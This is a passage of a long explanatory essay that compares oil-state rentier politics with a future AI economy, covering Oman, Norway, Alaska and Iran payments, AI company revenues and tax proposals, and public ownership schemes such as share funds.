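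Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who received the money. Until the late 1960s, seven large Western companies kept most of the rent from oil in poorer countries. Then governments took over the companies' local operations, most often between 1973 and 1976, or forced the companies to accept worse terms. If a country exports $10 billion of oil and the foreign company keeps $8 billion, the ruler has $2 billion to spend. After nationalization, the ruler might have $8 billion from the same exports.

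The date of the break alone can't show that nationalization caused it. Oil prices also jumped twice in the 1970s, and a worldwide wave of democratization began in the middle of that decade. That wave might not have reached the oil states for reasons unrelated to nationalization.

Government budgets provide a more direct test. In *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018) blame much of the disagreement on bad revenue data, which had led many researchers to use a country's total resource income instead. With better data on what governments collect, they repeated the most convincing earlier tests and found a political resource curse. In the published version, they report that the effect is large, holds up under many statistical methods, and comes from changes in government revenue rather than in resource income. This fits Andersen and Ross's explanation well,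 because oil helps a ruler much less if somebody else gets the money.

### Whether taxpayers watch more closely

Country data can't show how individuals think, so some researchers have tested the tax explanation with experiments. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) reports experiments with 1,863 people in Indonesia, run as part of a public awareness campaign. The experiments compared how people act when the government's money comes from taxes with how they act when it comes from a windfall, such as income from natural resources. Taxes made people more inclined to monitor the government. In 2022, another team reran Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of eight claims, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*. Rerunning the analysis doesn't show whether people elsewhere would react the same way.

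Unlike oil money, tax money is money that people have worked for and have usually had in their possession before the government takes it. Sjursen's *Accountability and taxation* tested these two features in an experiment and found that taxation increased people's demand for accountability when both were present. If this holds outside the experiment, a tax that employers deduct before payday may attract less scrutiny than one people pay themselves.

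The kind of tax seems to matter in real budgets too. Dom (2018), in *Taxation and accountability in sub-Saharan Africa*, found that governments relying more on tax revenue were more accountable, and that this link came mostly from direct taxes such as income tax. A sales tax is easier to overlook because it is part of the price.

The experiments support the idea that paying taxes makes people care more about how officials spend the money, but they don't show that officials respond. Taxpayers still need an election, a newspaper or a court to hold officials accountable, and the angry peasants Waterbury described had none of these.

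### Why Oman built schools

Rentier-state theory expects an oil-rich ruler to spend generously on the population to keep it quiet, but formal models of politics in oil states predict the opposite. In these models, the ruler gains little from healthy and educated workers because the treasury doesn't depend on their taxes, and educated people may be harder to control.

Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, found examples of both. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had kept the same autocrat since that decade. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same period. (Child mortality normally counts deaths before the age of five and infant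 mortality only those before the age of one. If the figures follow this usage, the real gap was even wider.)

Oman was producing oil by the late 1960s, but Sultan Said bin Taimur still refused to spend much on the public. The 1968 budget gave 75% to defense, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. The sultan told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

A rebellion started in Oman's southern region of Dhofar in 1965. By 1968 its leaders were openly Marxist and wanted to overthrow the government of all Oman. The main grievance was that the country stayed poor while its oil income grew and neighboring countries prospered. In 1969 another group began organizing discontented young people in the north. The sultan's son Qaboos and his British backers concluded that Oman needed development to prevent a revolution, and in July 1970 they removed the sultan.

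Government spending more than doubled by 1971, to 46 million rials, and rose another 70% the next year. The number of pupils grew from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by December, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil income was rising fast enough for Qaboos to pay for both schools and soldiers. Defense and security still took 45% of a much larger budget in 1975. The government had defeated the rebels in Dhofar by 1976, but it kept providing the services.

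Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern around the world. They identified countries where a mass movement seriously threatened the regime, and used countries that had not faced such a threat to estimate how education and health would have developed without it. In oil-rich countries, threats to the central government led to more equal access to health care and education over the following 15 years. Secondary school enrollment was about 15 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Threats brought no consistent improvement in countries without much oil, whose rulers had less money to spend. They also brought none in oil states where the rebels wanted to break away, presumably because better public services do little to satisfy people who want a separate country.

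The result is strongest for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution. Repression also increased after these threats, so people got both schools and more policing. Revolts don't occur at random, so countries that had one may differ from the others in ways the method can't fully account for. Archival records from Oman help with this problem because they show Qaboos and British officials discussing development as a way to prevent revolution.

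Cordella and Onder (2020) find in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while handing over a small share can trigger it.

Rulers have also needed people as soldiers. Alesina, Reich and Riboni (2017), in *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, argue that when states replaced mercenaries with conscripts from the late eighteenth century, elites took less for themselves and provided more public services so that people would be willing to fight. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and attribute the growth of armies mainly to railroads, which let states move and supply huge forces in the nineteenth century. They find little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in how many people states mobilized. In the late twentieth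 century, precise long-range weapons made mass armies less useful, which removed one reason for rulers to keep the population healthy and loyal. Public services don't necessarily shrink along with armies, though, since many rich democracies kept their schools and pensions after ending conscription.

### Countries that were democratic before they had oil

Norway discovered its large oil fields in 1969. It had elected a parliament since 1814, its governments had answered to that parliament since 1884, and women had voted on the same terms as men since 1913. Norway was still fully democratic in 1995, when fuel exports were 13.5% of its GDP, a larger share than Iran's in 1983. The government kept taxing people heavily and saved much of the oil income in a state fund.

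Norway is only one country, and it was also fairly rich and had a competent civil service. Masi and Ricciuti studied 12 countries that experienced oil shocks in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (2019). They compared each country with a weighted mix of countries that had been similar beforehand but had no such shock. If the country's democracy score had matched the mix's for years and then diverged after the shock, oil was a plausible cause. Democracy suffered in the long run in most of the 12 countries, but not in those that had been highly democratic before the shock.

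Voters who already control their government can decide what it does with the oil money and remove leaders who try to keep it, while a dictator who finds oil doesn't answer to voters. But with so few countries to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of earlier democracy from that of earlier wealth. In Ross's equation, an oil field of a given size also does less harm in a richer country.

A country with a history of democracy can still lose it. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades from 1958 while depending heavily on oil, then lost them under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro.

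### A tendency with conditions

In Latin America as a whole, the pattern seems to be the opposite. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in the region have been more democratic on average than their neighbors, and that dictatorships were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. Dunning's explanation is that rich families resist democracy because they expect poor voters to tax them. If the government can pay for schools and pensions out of oil income, the rich have less to fear from an election. Low taxes are supposed to weaken the public's demand for democracy, but they can also make the rich less opposed to it.

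In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and, under certain conditions, is associated with violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. The claim about regimes is narrower than the question in the title of Ross's 2001 article, because it concerns whether dictatorships survive, not whether democracies fail. It also fits the other research better. Haber and Menaldo have shown that oil has no single effect that holds for every country and century. But since about 1980, dictatorships have tended to last longer when the government itself collects large oil revenues, although Latin America is a large exception.

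How well a government treats people is partly independent of whether they can vote it out. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950 and had not been resource-rich before. Incomes rose and stayed higher, education improved and fewer infants died, while democratic institutions grew weaker. Something similar happened in Oman after 1970. More children survived and went to school, but Omanis could not vote the sultan out.

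## How far the comparison with oil states applies to AI companies

The research on oil states is about governments, not AI companies. A government that lives on oil money can neglect people it is supposed to educate and protect. A company owes the public only the products it sells them, so a shoemaker that switches to army boots hasn't neglected anyone. The comparison therefore has to take one of two forms.

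Drago and Laine argue for two versions of the comparison, which differ in who corresponds to the oil state's ruler. In the tax version, it is a government that comes to depend on taxes from AI companies and no longer needs a population with wages to tax. In the customer version, it is an AI company that comes to depend on payments from institutions and no longer needs households' subscriptions.

| In an oil state | Tax version | Customer version |
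|---|---|---|
| The ruler | A government | An AI company |
| Income from oil | Taxes on AI profits | Payments from businesses, governments and investors |
| People the ruler doesn't need to tax | Workers who have lost their wages | Households that pay little or nothing for AI |
| What those people may lose | Schools, health care, political rights | Influence over how AI behaves |

The oil studies apply only to the tax version, since they measure what governments collect and how they behave. Evidence for the customer version has to come from markets such as medicine, where companies develop few drugs for people who can't pay. Customers can also switch to a rival more easily than citizens can move to another country. If one AI company drops households that are still willing to pay for chatbots, another will want to serve them.

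### How much AI profit a government would need

In the 2025 fiscal year, the US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion, including roughly $4.4 trillion from individual income and payroll taxes. At the 21% federal tax rate on profits, replacing those taxes would take about $21 trillion a year in extra taxable profit. Total US corporate earnings are also $4.4 trillion a year, so profits would have to grow almost sixfold, or the government would have to take a much larger share of them, as oil states do.

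A government can take a larger share of oil wealth more easily than of AI wealth, because an oil field can't move to a country with lower taxes. An AI company can at least try to book its profits abroad, although its data centers are harder to move. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and last, describes the political scientist Carles Boix's theory that owners of wealth that can't leave have more to fear from voters who might tax it, and so have more reason to support a dictator. If AI wealth is mobile, its owners may mind democracy less than oil field owners would, but the government will also collect less from them.

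Most countries have no large AI company to tax. If AI replaced their workers, their governments would lose wage taxes and gain little in return. They might still want to look after their people but be unable to afford it, which is nearly the opposite of a rentier state's problem.

### Who takes the place of the foreign buyer

Beblawi's definition of a rentier state required the rent to come from abroad. An oil exporter's ruler can let the local population stay poor without losing sales, because drivers in Japan or Italy buy the oil with wages they earn there. If AI replaces work everywhere, AI companies will have no foreign wage earners to sell to.

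A single country could be in an oil exporter's position for a while if its AI companies sell abroad. American AI companies sell to German carmakers, whose customers earn wages in Germany, so the US government could tax the income from those sales even if American wages fell. But German companies can use the same models to replace their own workers, and then the carmakers would lose customers too.

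Within one country, much of the money that businesses pay for AI ultimately comes from households, as the example of the bank showed. A government that let households become poor would therefore shrink the AI profits it hoped to tax. It couldn't make up the difference by buying AI itself. If the Pentagon paid an AI company $10 billion and the company kept $3 billion as profit, the Treasury would get back about $0.6 billion in tax. For the tax version to work, capital owners and investing companies would have to buy enough to replace household spending. That is possible in principle, but the economy would be very different from today's.

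The customer version doesn't have this difficulty. If the Pentagon pays an AI company $10 billion, that is revenue for the company whether the government taxed or borrowed to get the money. An army or a foreign state fund can play the role that the Japanese driver plays for an oil state, and AI companies already receive money from both.

### Whether AI companies can collect rents

Oil brings a ruler large rents, but AI companies could have enormous revenue and little surplus if competition forces them to sell at close to cost.

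The case for expecting a large surplus is that AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. In symbols, if C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q and two companies would produce Q₁ and Q₂,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Suppose training a model costs $3 billion and answering everyone's questions for a year costs another $1 billion. One company could serve the whole market for $4 billion, while two companies that each trained a model would spend $7 billion in total. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has this cost structure, and that companies with more users collect more data to improve their models, which brings in still more users.

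Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They argue that a competitor can match today's best model about six months later at a fraction of the cost, partly because training methods keep getting more efficient. Training also follows a power law, in which each further improvement takes a multiple of the computing used before, so a slightly worse model can be far cheaper to train. They add that user data matters less than it did, because companies now improve models mainly by having them practice on problems with checkable answers.

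How much a company earns then depends on how long its lead lasts. Say a model costs $3 billion to train and brings in $700 million a month above running costs until a free equivalent appears. With a six-month lead, the company earns $4.2 billion and comes out $1.2 billion ahead. With a three-month lead, it earns $2.1 billion and loses $0.9 billion. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. It also reports that four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. (OpenRouter's users can change models easily, so they may care more about price than a bank would.)

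The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen. Dubach, in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that it falls by a median of 50-fold a year. Dubach's own example shows a slower fall. Matching the original GPT-4 on hard science questions cost $30 per million tokens read in early 2023 and now costs under $0.10, a 300-fold drop over three years, or about sevenfold a year.

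Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading companies can charge, but they aren't free to use. According to Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, against $5 and $30 for OpenAI's Sol. A job that reads three million tokens and writes one million would cost $24 with Kimi K3, $32 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $45 with Sol. If Kimi K3 needed twice as many tokens for the same job, it would cost $48, more than either of the others.

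None of this has stopped customers from paying for the newest models. Many businesses don't want last year's AI, whereas last year's oil is as useful as this year's. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year even though cheap alternatives were close behind its models. Yet in the third quarter of 2026 it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. This fits a future that Goldstein and Salib describe, in which AI companies have huge revenue, very thin profit margins and great power. The loss could also be a temporary effect of rapid expansion.

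The surplus may go to other companies instead. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing, where most of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments will be spent. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* warns that a handful of companies could control the bottlenecks that AI depends on, including data. A government can tax a chipmaker as well as an AI company, so concentration in chips would be enough for the tax version of the comparison to hold. But if competition also lowered the price of chips, the gains would go to the businesses and households that use AI, and the government would have to tax those users.

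The argument that AI companies serve whoever pays them doesn't require those companies to earn rents. A company that only breaks even still has to please its customers, and thin margins make it more afraid of losing a large one. If it keeps $2 of every $100 in sales as profit, losing a client that provides $5 of that $100 could wipe out its profit before it can cut costs. Open-weight models help households by giving them an alternative that no bank or ministry can change, but households still depend on someone being willing to train the next model and give it away.

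### A resource that improves

Oil wells run dry, and demand for oil may one day disappear. Drago and Laine note that this gives oil states a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, and to educate people to work in them. They expect AI to make the resource curse stronger because AI doesn't run out and keeps improving, so a government that relies on AI revenue would never need to prepare for losing it.

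An oil state needs few people to pump the oil, but it still needs people to guard the ruler. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that a government risks a coup if it treats the population they come from too badly. AI could do much of the work of soldiers and police, and better surveillance could stop a protest before it grows. Drago and Laine make a similar point about Oman, where a rebellion led to new schools and clinics. They doubt that a revolt could frighten a government with advanced AI, and think a ruler could later take back any concessions.

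These arguments are strong where AI can replace soldiers, officials and engineers, but they treat AI in general as if it were one company's or one country's income. An oil field can produce for decades after drilling, but a model may lose most of its market within a year, and an AI company has to keep paying for chips and research to stay in business. Until AI can do that research alone, the company needs its researchers, and any government that taxes it benefits from having more researchers.

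Cheaper AI could also lead rulers to provide more for their citizens, even if the rulers gain no more from doing so. If an AI tutor costs a few dollars per child, even a government that gains little from educated citizens may provide one. Such a government would be less likely to provide things that stay expensive, such as housing.

### Democracies that already exist

Masi and Ricciuti's finding that oil did no long-run damage in highly democratic countries is probably the best reason to doubt the tax version for rich democracies. Voters there already control the government and could decide how to use AI taxes before losing their economic importance. But Norway is only a partial test, because its government still needed taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers after it found oil, and a government with advanced AI might need far fewer of them.

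Von Knebel collects reasons to think this would matter. Rulers gave people the vote partly because they needed mass armies, taxes to pay for them and educated workers. Democracies then lasted partly because they did better than dictatorships in growth, war and decision-making. AI could weaken rulers' original reasons for extending the vote and also help dictators process information, which they used to do badly. Some of the evidence for these explanations is disputed. For example, studies disagree about whether democracies are more innovative. An institution can also outlast the conditions that created it, since people who have the vote will try to keep it.

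In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson argues that people would keep control even without wages. People would still own the companies and computers and receive the income from them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Davidson guesses that, if AI systems reliably do what people want, extreme concentration of power in a few people is about ten times more likely than all people losing power.

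Kulveit replied in the comments that shares and tax payments have value only while the state enforces the owner's rights, so people would depend on the state more than before. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. A co-author answered that someone who loses their savings today can still go to work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. The co-author added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since gone public, so they can now buy its shares, although people who bought in November missed the earlier gains.

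Kulveit also questioned whether owning something on paper gives a person any control. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly, as one was beheaded and another overthrown. By that argument, owners would notice a challenge to their control and fight it.

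Davidson argues persuasively against the claim that everyone loses power, but the argument gives little reason to think households would fare better in either version of the oil comparison. Davidson accepts that states may lose their reason to serve citizens whose work has no value, and that power could pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. A family without shares would be no better off being ignored by these people than by AI systems.

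The other disagreement is about time. Davidson thinks a gradual problem leaves people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. Antoine Vergne (2025), in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, accepts Drago and Laine's diagnosis but thinks elections and legislatures are too slow to act on it. He would add citizens' assemblies, whose members are ordinary people chosen by lot. In France, an assembly of 150 people met for seven weekends in 2019 and 2020 and produced 149 climate proposals, more than 60% of which Vergne says are now policy. This shows that ordinary people can work through a complicated subject quickly, but not that a government would follow their advice once it no longer needed them.

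Waiting to respond could also be risky. One study von Knebel cites found that only about a fifth of democracies that start becoming more autocratic avoid complete breakdown.

### What survives, and how to detect it

The customer version of the comparison is more plausible, though it has little to do with oil. It requires only that some payers matter more to the company than households do, without any need for foreign buyers, rents or a failure of democracy. Anthropic already has such payers. The predicted loss is also smaller, because people who have no influence over an AI company can still have good schools and a vote.

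The tax version of the comparison is still useful as a warning about particular countries. It would apply where AI profits had grown to several times the size of all profits today, no longer depended on household spending, and went to a government that voters did not already control. China, which has leading AI companies and no competitive national elections, fits the last condition better than the United States does. But Chinese companies give away many of their best models, which leaves less profit to tax.

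Drago and Laine proposed a test for the tax version. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. By their figures, oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They would conclude that the curse is taking hold if other countries' revenue came to look more like that of these three. But they also cite Norway as a country that escaped the curse, so the test can show that a government has become less dependent on its people's wages, but not that it has started to neglect them.

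*Economic Structural Monitor*, a website that tracks six countries, turns the test into an index:

corporate tax share − income tax share − payroll tax share.

For US federal revenue in 2025, the index is about 9 − 51 − 33 = −75. If Congress replaced half of the payroll tax with a sales tax, the index would rise by about 17 points even if AI had changed nothing. The site says that policy affects the numbers in this way and that an effect of AI probably won't be visible yet.

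The index could also miss a real change. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2025) expect that governments may turn to consumption taxes once AI displaces workers, and that these taxes could later fail too. Corporate taxes might then stay low long after wages had collapsed. Sales taxes could also make households look like important taxpayers when they weren't. If a government pays a jobless family $20,000 a year and takes back $4,000 in sales tax, the family is only returning part of the government's own money.

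A better test would be the share of government revenue that households pay out of their own earnings and savings, whatever the tax is called. The tax version of the comparison would be coming true if that share fell below half without a major change in tax law, while taxes on AI and chip companies rose. Neglect would need a separate measure, such as whether spending on schools fell while total revenue grew.

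The obvious measure for the customer version is households' share of revenue at the companies with the best models. AI companies don't publish this share, and Anthropic's accounts show only that its own can't be much above 26%. Outsiders can more easily time how long large clients have a new capability before everyone else does. OpenAI has said it will sometimes build for paying customers first, so its free users could check whether their wait grows from weeks to years.

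## Whether public payments or shared ownership would restore leverage

If wages shrink, governments could pay people an income, or give them shares in AI companies or rights to computing power. A company that charges $20 a month for a chatbot receives the same amount whether the subscriber earned the money or got it from the state. Someone living on public payments can therefore cancel, switch to a rival or join a boycott like any other customer.

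Someone who lives on public payments depends on whoever sets them, and has less leverage over that payer than a worker has over an employer. Workers can withhold work the employer needs, and a government that relies on income taxes loses money when its taxpayers do badly. People who only receive payments have little that the government needs and can't get payments from another government without moving abroad, so their main protection is the vote.

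Voting can be a strong protection for public payments. Andrea Campbell found in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the US public pension, helped turn older Americans into the country's most politically active age group, and that they defended their benefits effectively. But younger workers expect to collect those benefits later, and retirees feel they earned them by paying payroll taxes for decades. A payment to people who have never had a job would lack that sense of having been earned. Even Social Security faces an automatic cut of about a quarter in 2032 unless Congress acts.

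### More to spend, but a smaller share

Public payments could make households richer and still leave them less important as customers. In a hypothetical economy with total spending of 100, households spend 70 and other buyers spend 30. If total spending then grows tenfold while household spending doubles, both after inflation, households can buy twice as much as before, but their share of spending falls from 70% to 14% (140 of 1,000).

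The other buyers now spend 860, about six times as much as households. If an AI company's revenue were split the same way, households would have to be more than six times as willing to leave as institutions before the company sided with households in a conflict. Households would still gain a lot in absolute terms, because a market of 140 can support more products for them than a market of 70.

How far a payment falls behind depends on the rule for raising it. Suppose it initially buys 10 of the economy's 100 units of goods. Suppose also that by the time the economy reaches 1,000 units, prices have doubled and wages have risen by half after inflation.

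| Rule for the payment | What it buys later | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of money | 5 | 0.5% |
| Rises with prices | 10 | 1% |
| Rises with wages | 15 | 1.5% |
| Fixed share of the economy | 100 | 10% |

Only the last rule maintains recipients' relative purchasing power. A government that promised to follow it would have to raise payments tenfold for people whose work it might no longer need.

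### Cash in Alaska and Iran

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income, provides the money, and state law sets a formula for the dividend based on the fund's earnings. The dividend is very popular. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, 83% said no.

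In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Alaska Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so residents got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but the state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend has to compete for money each year like any other program. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising a full dividend, but the legislature still refused to pay for one. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, while the formula would have given about $3,800.

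Legislators cut the dividend because Alaska has no state income tax, so a bigger dividend leaves less money for schools and roads, and many of the voters who wanted the dividend opposed a new tax. Economists at the University of Alaska Anchorage found in 2016 that, of the options they studied for closing the deficit, a dividend cut would hurt low-income households most. People in these households could vote, and many had jobs. Their influence was enough to preserve the dividend for over 40 years, but not to keep it at the amount set by law.

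Inflation cut the value of Iran's public payments without the government having to decide anything. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the subsidized prices of fuel, electricity and bread, and began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month, then about $45. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018), in *Cash transfers and labor supply*, put this at 29% of the median household's income. They found no sign that the payments made people work less overall. But the amount stayed the same for years while prices rose, roughly tripling by 2017, so it bought about a third of what it had at first.

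When the government asked better-off Iranians to give up the payment in 2014, about 73 million people applied to keep it and only 2.4 million declined. The government had put the first payments in people's bank accounts before it raised prices, but let them withdraw the money only after prices had gone up. This timing may explain why it was generous at the start, when it needed the public to accept expensive fuel. Once people had accepted it, the government had less reason to protect the payment from inflation. A sudden rise in gasoline prices in 2019 set off protests in which security forces killed hundreds of people, and the government then introduced another payment.

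### Raising the money

AI-driven growth won't necessarily give governments money to spare. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model the public finances of the European Union, where governments tax labor more heavily than capital. With every amount measured as a share of the economy's value added,

deficit = public services − τ_L × labor income − τ_K × capital income − τ_C × private consumption − other net revenue,

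where τ_L, τ_K and τ_C are the tax rates on labor income, capital income and consumption. Other net revenue is all other taxes minus cash benefits and the rest of government spending. If a country taxes labor income at 40% and capital income at 20%, for example, and 5% of all income moves from labor to capital, the government loses 1% of value added in revenue.

In the study's main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. The economy grows by 12%, and people want 11.3% more public services. If governments provide them without changing tax rates, the deficit rises by nearly 1% of value added. Governments could expand services by 7.3% without increasing the deficit. If they didn't expand services at all, the deficit would fall by 1.5% of value added.

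This is a mild scenario for households, because wages rise and everyone who loses a task finds other work. Bastani and colleagues note that they would understate the problem if governments had to raise benefits for displaced workers. They also find that holding cash benefits constant after inflation, or tying them to wages, would save more than enough to cover the extra deficit. Benefits would then grow more slowly than the economy, as in the middle rows of the table above.

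Countries that don't own the machines are worse off. If foreign investors supply all the extra capital, the deficit rises even when public services stay fixed, because the owners spend their income abroad and may pay tax on it there too.

A tax on AI use could reach some of that income. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a percentage (such as 10%) added to the bill for the tokens, or units of text, that an AI model processes. The country where people use the model would collect the tax, even if the model runs on servers abroad, which would help countries that have no AI companies to tax. Cloud providers would check how many tokens the AI company had processed. If they couldn't, a standard rate based on average use would apply, and if that failed too, auditors would inspect the system from inside.

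The proposal taxes only final consumption, so a business that uses AI to make something else pays nothing. Economists often prefer this approach because taxing businesses' inputs distorts how they produce things. But the tax would miss most of AI companies' revenue. Consumers were paying OpenAI about $20 billion a year in August 2026, and Anthropic's smaller customers, some of which are firms, paid about $9 billion in the year to September. A 10% tax on all of that would raise $2.9 billion, less than $9 per American, even if all those customers lived in the United States. Taxing businesses too would raise about $13 billion from the two companies at their latest run rates, or $38 per American.

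These amounts would grow with AI revenue, but a token tax limited to consumers has the wrong base for replacing lost wages, because the government could tax a smaller share of that revenue if households' share shrank. Unlike the tax on automated tasks in *The AI Layoff Trap*, the token tax would also do little to slow layoffs, because a company that replaced its call center with AI would not pay it.

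Irwin and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. Organizations that run models on their own computers are hard to audit, and the countries that host the big AI companies may block such taxes. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

### Vouchers for AI

A government could give people vouchers that can only be spent on AI, instead of cash. If it gave the five million subscribers from the opening example $20 a month each, AI companies would get the same $1.2 billion a year and would have to compete for it. The vouchers would give people more influence than they have when the government chooses one chatbot for everyone, as Estonia did for its students.

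Vouchers for AI give people less leverage over AI companies than cash does. People with cash can decide that no chatbot is worth $20 and buy groceries instead. People with a voucher lose it if they don't use it, so they will take the best AI on offer even if it is bad. They can punish one company by switching to another, but not the whole industry, which would still receive the voucher money if every company put advertisements in its answers.

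The government would also have to decide which products qualify. The American food-stamp program lets people choose their groceries but excludes alcohol and hot meals. With AI vouchers, officials could require a model to meet their standard of political neutrality, as the 2025 executive order did for models that federal agencies buy. A company that refused would lose household customers as well as government ones.

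### Shares with few votes

Owning part of an AI company could give people an income that no legislature has to approve each year. Whether it gives them any control depends on the votes attached to the shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
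| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one company | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders would win a vote on general matters even if every other voter opposed them. Their 50.1% of the vote also decides the board seats that the trust doesn't fill, so investors who bought shares in November can't elect a director without the founders' support. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, which may make them more willing to protect the public, but the public doesn't choose them.

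Shareholders have one legal power that customers lack. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects, including those who buy nothing from it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so 2,000 people with $1,000 each could bring a case. They would probably lose, because courts seldom overrule directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

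The income is uncertain too. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that there will be no dividends, so people can get money out only by selling their shares, along with the votes. Households without savings can't buy shares.

### Funds that own shares for everyone

A public fund could hold shares on behalf of people who can't afford them. The largest example is Norway's oil fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The government may spend about 3% of the fund's value each year through the ordinary budget, rather than the fund sending checks to citizens, so Norwegians influence how the money is used by voting for parliament.

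The fund votes at company meetings, but its stakes are small. In November 2025 it opposed Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, where it held about 1% of the shares, but more than 75% of the votes supported the package. The fund can also sell its shares in companies that break its ethical rules. That same month, Norway's parliament suspended exclusions under those rules while the government reviewed them. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. A country that relies on technology companies for its income has a strong reason to keep its shares in them.

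OpenAI has proposed an American fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. In the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would invest in both AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Investing in both would protect people's income if competition moved profits from AI companies to their clients, but it would also leave the fund with fewer votes at any one AI company.

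In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of its shares. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the talks were at a very early stage and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The hope was that other AI companies would hand over similar stakes, but it was unclear whether they supported the idea, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Semafor describes Sam Altman's idea as a mix of the Alaska Permanent Fund and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

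At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5% a year, each person would get about $6. Alaska's fund, by comparison, holds more than $100,000 per resident.

The reports don't specify what voting rights the stake would carry. When the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. A similar deal with OpenAI would give the public almost no say. Trump's argument for public stakes was that people would benefit from AI and so "they're going to like it better", which is about approval rather than control. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt.

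Government ownership could also weaken the public's protection. The White House had recently asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and a delay cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion by being cautious.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes a bill meant to give the public real control over the largest AI companies. The companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock to a fund, which would use its votes to block decisions that harm Americans. A yearly payout of 5% of the fund's value would give each person a little over $1,000. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to raise that money. Selling 5% of its shares every year would reduce a 50% stake to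 about 30% after ten years.

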